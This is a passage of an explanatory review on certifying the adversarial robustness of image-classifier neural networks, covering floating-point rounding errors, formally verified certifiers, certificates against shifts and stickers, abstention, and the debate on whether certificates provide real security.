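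The hardest switch adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. In that order, the 64-bit result is 512. If 2⁵³ comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that follows only the first order misses the second result. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, and all of them missed both this switch and the one that detects the number format. None of the eight computing environments they tried triggered the 512-ones switch, but several triggered the easier switches.

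These networks show that a certificate doesn't protect against someone who supplies the weights. Because they are sabotaged, they don't show that ordinary networks fail in this way. Szász and colleagues prove that IBP is sound for the deployed program if both use the same number format, rounding and order of additions, but they offer no practically sound verifier. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* assumes the same match. Many deployed systems don't have a fixed order of additions, because they split sums among parallel processors.

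Another approach is to apply general software verifiers to the network's code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) studied this systematically in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Their example is SoftSign, an activation function that, in exact arithmetic, never decreases as its input increases, but sometimes does when a program computes it in 32 bits. The software verifiers solved few of the test problems, and the largest test network had about 170,000 weights, a hundredth of the size of CNN7.

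### A certifier that is itself verified

A verifier can also contain ordinary programming errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found two in the code that Leino and colleagues published for certifying images with Lipschitz constants, and describe them in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. One error made the certifier underestimate the Lipschitz constants of networks with small weights. To show this, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those of the next, which barely changes the network's true Lipschitz constant. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent at an l2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. The other error made it certify, at every radius, any image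 whose class scores were all equal, although such an image lies on the boundary between classes. Rounding also made it compute Lipschitz constants of 0 for networks with extremely small weights.

Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. The certifier accepts an answer if the answer's lead over every other class is greater than ε · L, where L bounds how fast that lead can change as the input changes.

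Computing L requires an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate this constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early can produce a false certificate. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. This method replaces the layer's matrix M with MᵀM n times, takes the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and then takes the 2ⁿ-th root. For a matrix that doubles one number and leaves another unchanged, the true constant is 2. Gram iteration gives 2.236 before any iteration, 2.031 after one and 2.001 after two.

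Dafny proves that whenever the program certifies an output at ε, the class stays the same throughout the ε-ball around every input that produces this output. For this proof, Tobler and colleagues assume a few standard facts of linear algebra. The proof also covers the program's arithmetic, because the program calculates with exact fractions.

Computing with exact fractions is slow. The Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, though each certificate after that took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier also accepts only ReLU networks without biases or convolutions. Its CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 35.95 per cent at an l2 radius of 0.141 (36/255), while LipNeXt reaches 81.7 per cent at the same radius. The verified code causes very little of this difference, since the certified accuracy of the same network is only 0.22 points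 higher with the unverified code of Leino and colleagues.

### Extending the proof to rounded networks

The Dafny proof still assumes that the network itself calculates without rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether this assumption matters. Lipschitz bounds are usually loose, so the slack might absorb the rounding errors, and for three ordinary networks it did so in practice. Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search of the standard balls around certified test images found none.

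He then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In the 32-bit format, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so 0.53 becomes 0.5. The network was still 98.33 per cent accurate, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the ball that the network classified differently. The same change to the CIFAR-10 network, with a larger constant, led to 370 false certificates, or 7.9 per cent of the total.

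Rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, and using a larger constant can't solve this problem. Murray keeps the exact network's constant L and adds a separate allowance D for rounding. An answer gets a certificate only if its lead is greater than ε · L + D, where D has to cover the rounding error for every input in the ball. If the user also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, measurements from that run can reduce D.

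The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for the three networks of Tobler and colleagues.

| Dataset and l2 radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Sound for 32-bit arithmetic | Sound, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The allowance has little effect on the first two datasets. On CIFAR-10 it is, on average, slightly larger than ε · L, because the images have more pixel values and the radius is smaller. The resulting loss comes from assuming the worst possible rounding, since Murray's search found no false certificates for the unmodified network. His certifier correctly issues no certificates for the sabotaged networks.

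Bounding each neuron separately can reduce certified accuracy far more. Murray compared his certifier with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, using l-infinity boxes that fit inside his l2 balls. On the CIFAR-10 network, GPUPoly's certified accuracy dropped from 41.26 per cent to 3.00 per cent when it accounted for most of the rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. The certified accuracies in the earlier sections mostly assume exact arithmetic, so they may be too high as guarantees for the deployed program, even if false certificates are rare.

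Murray's program also replaces most of the slow exact calculation and computes the CIFAR-10 bounds in 19.5 seconds. It allows for rounding, but its Python code is unverified. A proof assistant, which is software that checks mathematical proofs, has checked only the theory behind it. The other certifier has verified code but assumes that the network computes without rounding. *TorchLean* (2026) brings networks and verifiers into the proof assistant Lean. It includes a proof that its IBP is sound, but its version of the full α,β-CROWN method is unfinished.

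### Rotations and shifts

Many harmless changes to an image lie far outside the usual epsilon-balls, so a certificate at 8/255 does not cover them. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white, a change of 255/255. Brightening a picture by 10 per cent raises a stored value of 200 to 220, a change of 20/255.

Shifts, rotations and simple changes of brightness have few parameters, so a verifier can split them into small steps. Suppose a picture slides sideways by t pixels, with t between 0 and 1, and the program blends neighbouring pixels. A pixel with value a then takes the value

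(1 − t) · a + t · b,

where b is the value of the neighbour that moves into its place. Over the whole slide, the pixel takes every value between a and b. One box that contained all these images would also contain countless images that no slide produces, and IBP would probably fail on it.

If the verifier cuts the slide into 125 steps, no pixel varies by more than 1/125 within a step, because a and b differ by at most 1 at any pixel. Each step then fits in a box that reaches about 1/255 to either side of its midpoint. If IBP certifies the same class on all 125 boxes, the predicted class is constant for the whole slide. Splitting is feasible here because the slide has only one parameter, instead of 3,072 pixel values.

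Rotations take more steps. Turning a 32 × 32 image by one degree moves its corners by about 0.38 pixels, so a range from −10 to 10 degrees moves them by more than seven pixels and needs about a thousand steps of the same size as before. Sliding the image horizontally and vertically as well multiplies the number of steps, and a range of two pixels each way gives hundreds of millions of combinations. Tighter relaxations, which track how all the pixels depend on the same angle, need fewer steps.

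The proof covers only changes that the formula describes. Turning a real object in front of a camera reveals new surfaces and moves shadows. No simple formula captures rain or fog exactly, so a proof about them would at best cover a simulation.

### Stickers

A sticker changes few pixels but may change them completely. On a CIFAR-10 image, a 5 × 5 pixel sticker can alter 75 colour values by up to their full range. This change can have an l2 length of up to 8.7, about 20 times 108/255, the largest standard benchmark radius.

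Voting can certify predictions against stickers without bounding the network. The program shows the classifier a vertical strip of the image, four pixels wide, and blanks out the rest. The classifier votes for a class at each of the strip's 32 positions, including those that wrap around the edge, and the program returns the class with the most votes. A sticker five pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the strips. In the worst case, it moves eight votes from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 16. A lead of more than 16 votes therefore certifies the prediction against every sticker of that width, whatever its pattern or position.

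For example, if "dog" gets 22 votes and "cat" gets 5, the lead is 17 and the image has a certificate. The certificate takes 32 runs of the network to compute and, unlike those from randomised smoothing, holds with certainty. But each vote relies on only an eighth of the image, which is often too little to recognise what the image shows. The certificate also depends on the number and size of the stickers. Two stickers of this size can touch 16 strips, so certifying against them would require a lead of more than 32 votes, which is impossible with 32 strips.

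### Constant answers and correct answers

Researchers measure certified accuracy on test images, whose correct labels they know. The result carries over well to new images from the same source. With 10,000 test images, a certified accuracy of 65 per cent has a standard error of about half a percentage point. This calculation doesn't apply to images from other sources. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard datasets are too uniform to show how certification would perform elsewhere.

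A new image in use has no known label, so a certificate for it proves only that the classifier's answer stays the same within the certified radius. The table, calculated from the results of Tobler and colleagues, shows how often a certified answer is also correct, at the same l2 radii as before.

| Dataset | Images with a certificate | Correct, if certified | Correct, if not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
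| MNIST | 95.7% | 99.6% | 70% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 95.1% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 77.9% | 40% |

On CIFAR-10, more than one in five certified answers are wrong. Certified answers are still correct much more often than uncertified ones, at least on unattacked images.

### Global robustness and abstention

No useful classifier can be robust everywhere, because images close to the boundary between two classes have neighbours on the other side. Leino and colleagues therefore let the classifier abstain. They call it globally robust at ε if, for any two inputs at most ε apart, it gives both the same class or abstains on at least one.

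Their method adds an extra output for abstaining. If j is the class with the highest score, the score of the extra output is

the largest value of yᵢ + ε · Lᵢⱼ over all other classes i,

where yᵢ is the score of class i and Lᵢⱼ bounds how fast the difference between the two scores can change. The classifier abstains if this value is higher than the score of class j. Consider again the image with scores of 3.1 for "dog" and 2.6 for "cat", where Lᵢⱼ is √2. At ε = 72/255 the extra output scores 3.00, and the classifier answers "dog". At ε = 108/255 it scores 3.20, and the classifier abstains. Training includes the extra output in the loss, so the network learns to keep its scores far enough apart.

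This rule makes the classifier globally robust. If it predicts "dog" at one input, "dog" has the highest score throughout the ε-ball, so at any input in the ball the classifier either predicts "dog" or abstains. The rule is stricter than necessary, because requiring a certificate of radius ε/2 would be enough. If the classifier then predicted different classes at two inputs no more than ε apart, their midpoint would lie in both certified balls and would have to belong to two classes at once, which is impossible.

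Global robustness also holds for inputs that appear in no dataset, which certified accuracy on a test set can't guarantee. But the CIFAR-10 network of Tobler and colleagues would abstain on 54 per cent of the test images, which someone else would then have to classify. An attacker can also push an image into the region where the classifier abstains. Abstaining prevents a wrong answer, but the image still goes unclassified. A classifier that abstains near its boundaries may also give a certified answer for an image unlike anything in its training data.

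### Do certificates make a classifier more secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", mainly because adversarial examples can be certified too. If an attacker changes a dog image enough to move it well inside the "cat" region, the incorrect "cat" label gets a certificate. A certificate therefore doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the image, and Cullen and colleagues conclude that only a missing certificate gives the user reliable information.

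This objection goes too far if the attacker can't exceed the certified radius. Suppose a user receives an altered image with a certificate at ε, and the original was at most ε away. The original then lies in the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same answer. The user can't tell whether an attack took place, but knows that any attack didn't change the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant under such a limit. Their objection applies when nothing enforces the limit, and real attackers can often make larger changes or use a rotation or a sticker instead.

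They also warn that certificates help attackers, who can skip the certified ball and search just outside it. This makes attacks beyond the radius more efficient but does not make any possible within it. They advise showing certificates only to trusted users. They also expect people to misread "guarantee" and neglect other precautions, but present no data on how users behave. Their call for openly audited certification software is better supported, because Tobler and colleagues found serious errors in published code.

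The fullest defence of certification, *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), predates this criticism. It concedes that few practitioners use certified defences and that real attackers don't keep to norm balls, but defends robustness within a small ball as a minimum requirement. Nobody can formally define which images look alike to people, but a classifier that changes its answer after an imperceptible change clearly fails under any such definition. The certificates for rotations and shifts support this view, because they consist of many proofs on small boxes. The argument is weaker for large balls, because people's own labels can change inside them, as they did for MNIST at ε = 0.4.

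Mangal and colleagues also argue that certification ends the cycle in which each new defence lasts only until someone finds a stronger attack. A sound certificate does end it, but only for changes within the ball. They add that accuracy, robustness and easy certification needn't conflict in theory if differently labelled images are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues found that they are in standard datasets.

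The two sides largely agree on what a certificate proves but disagree about its value to someone who deploys a classifier. That value depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker uploads altered pictures that also have to look normal to a human reviewer, most of the changes useful to the attacker may be small, and a certificate rules out those within its radius. If the attacker can choose any photograph or put a sticker on a road sign, a certificate for small pixel changes removes only one of many ways to cause a wrong answer.
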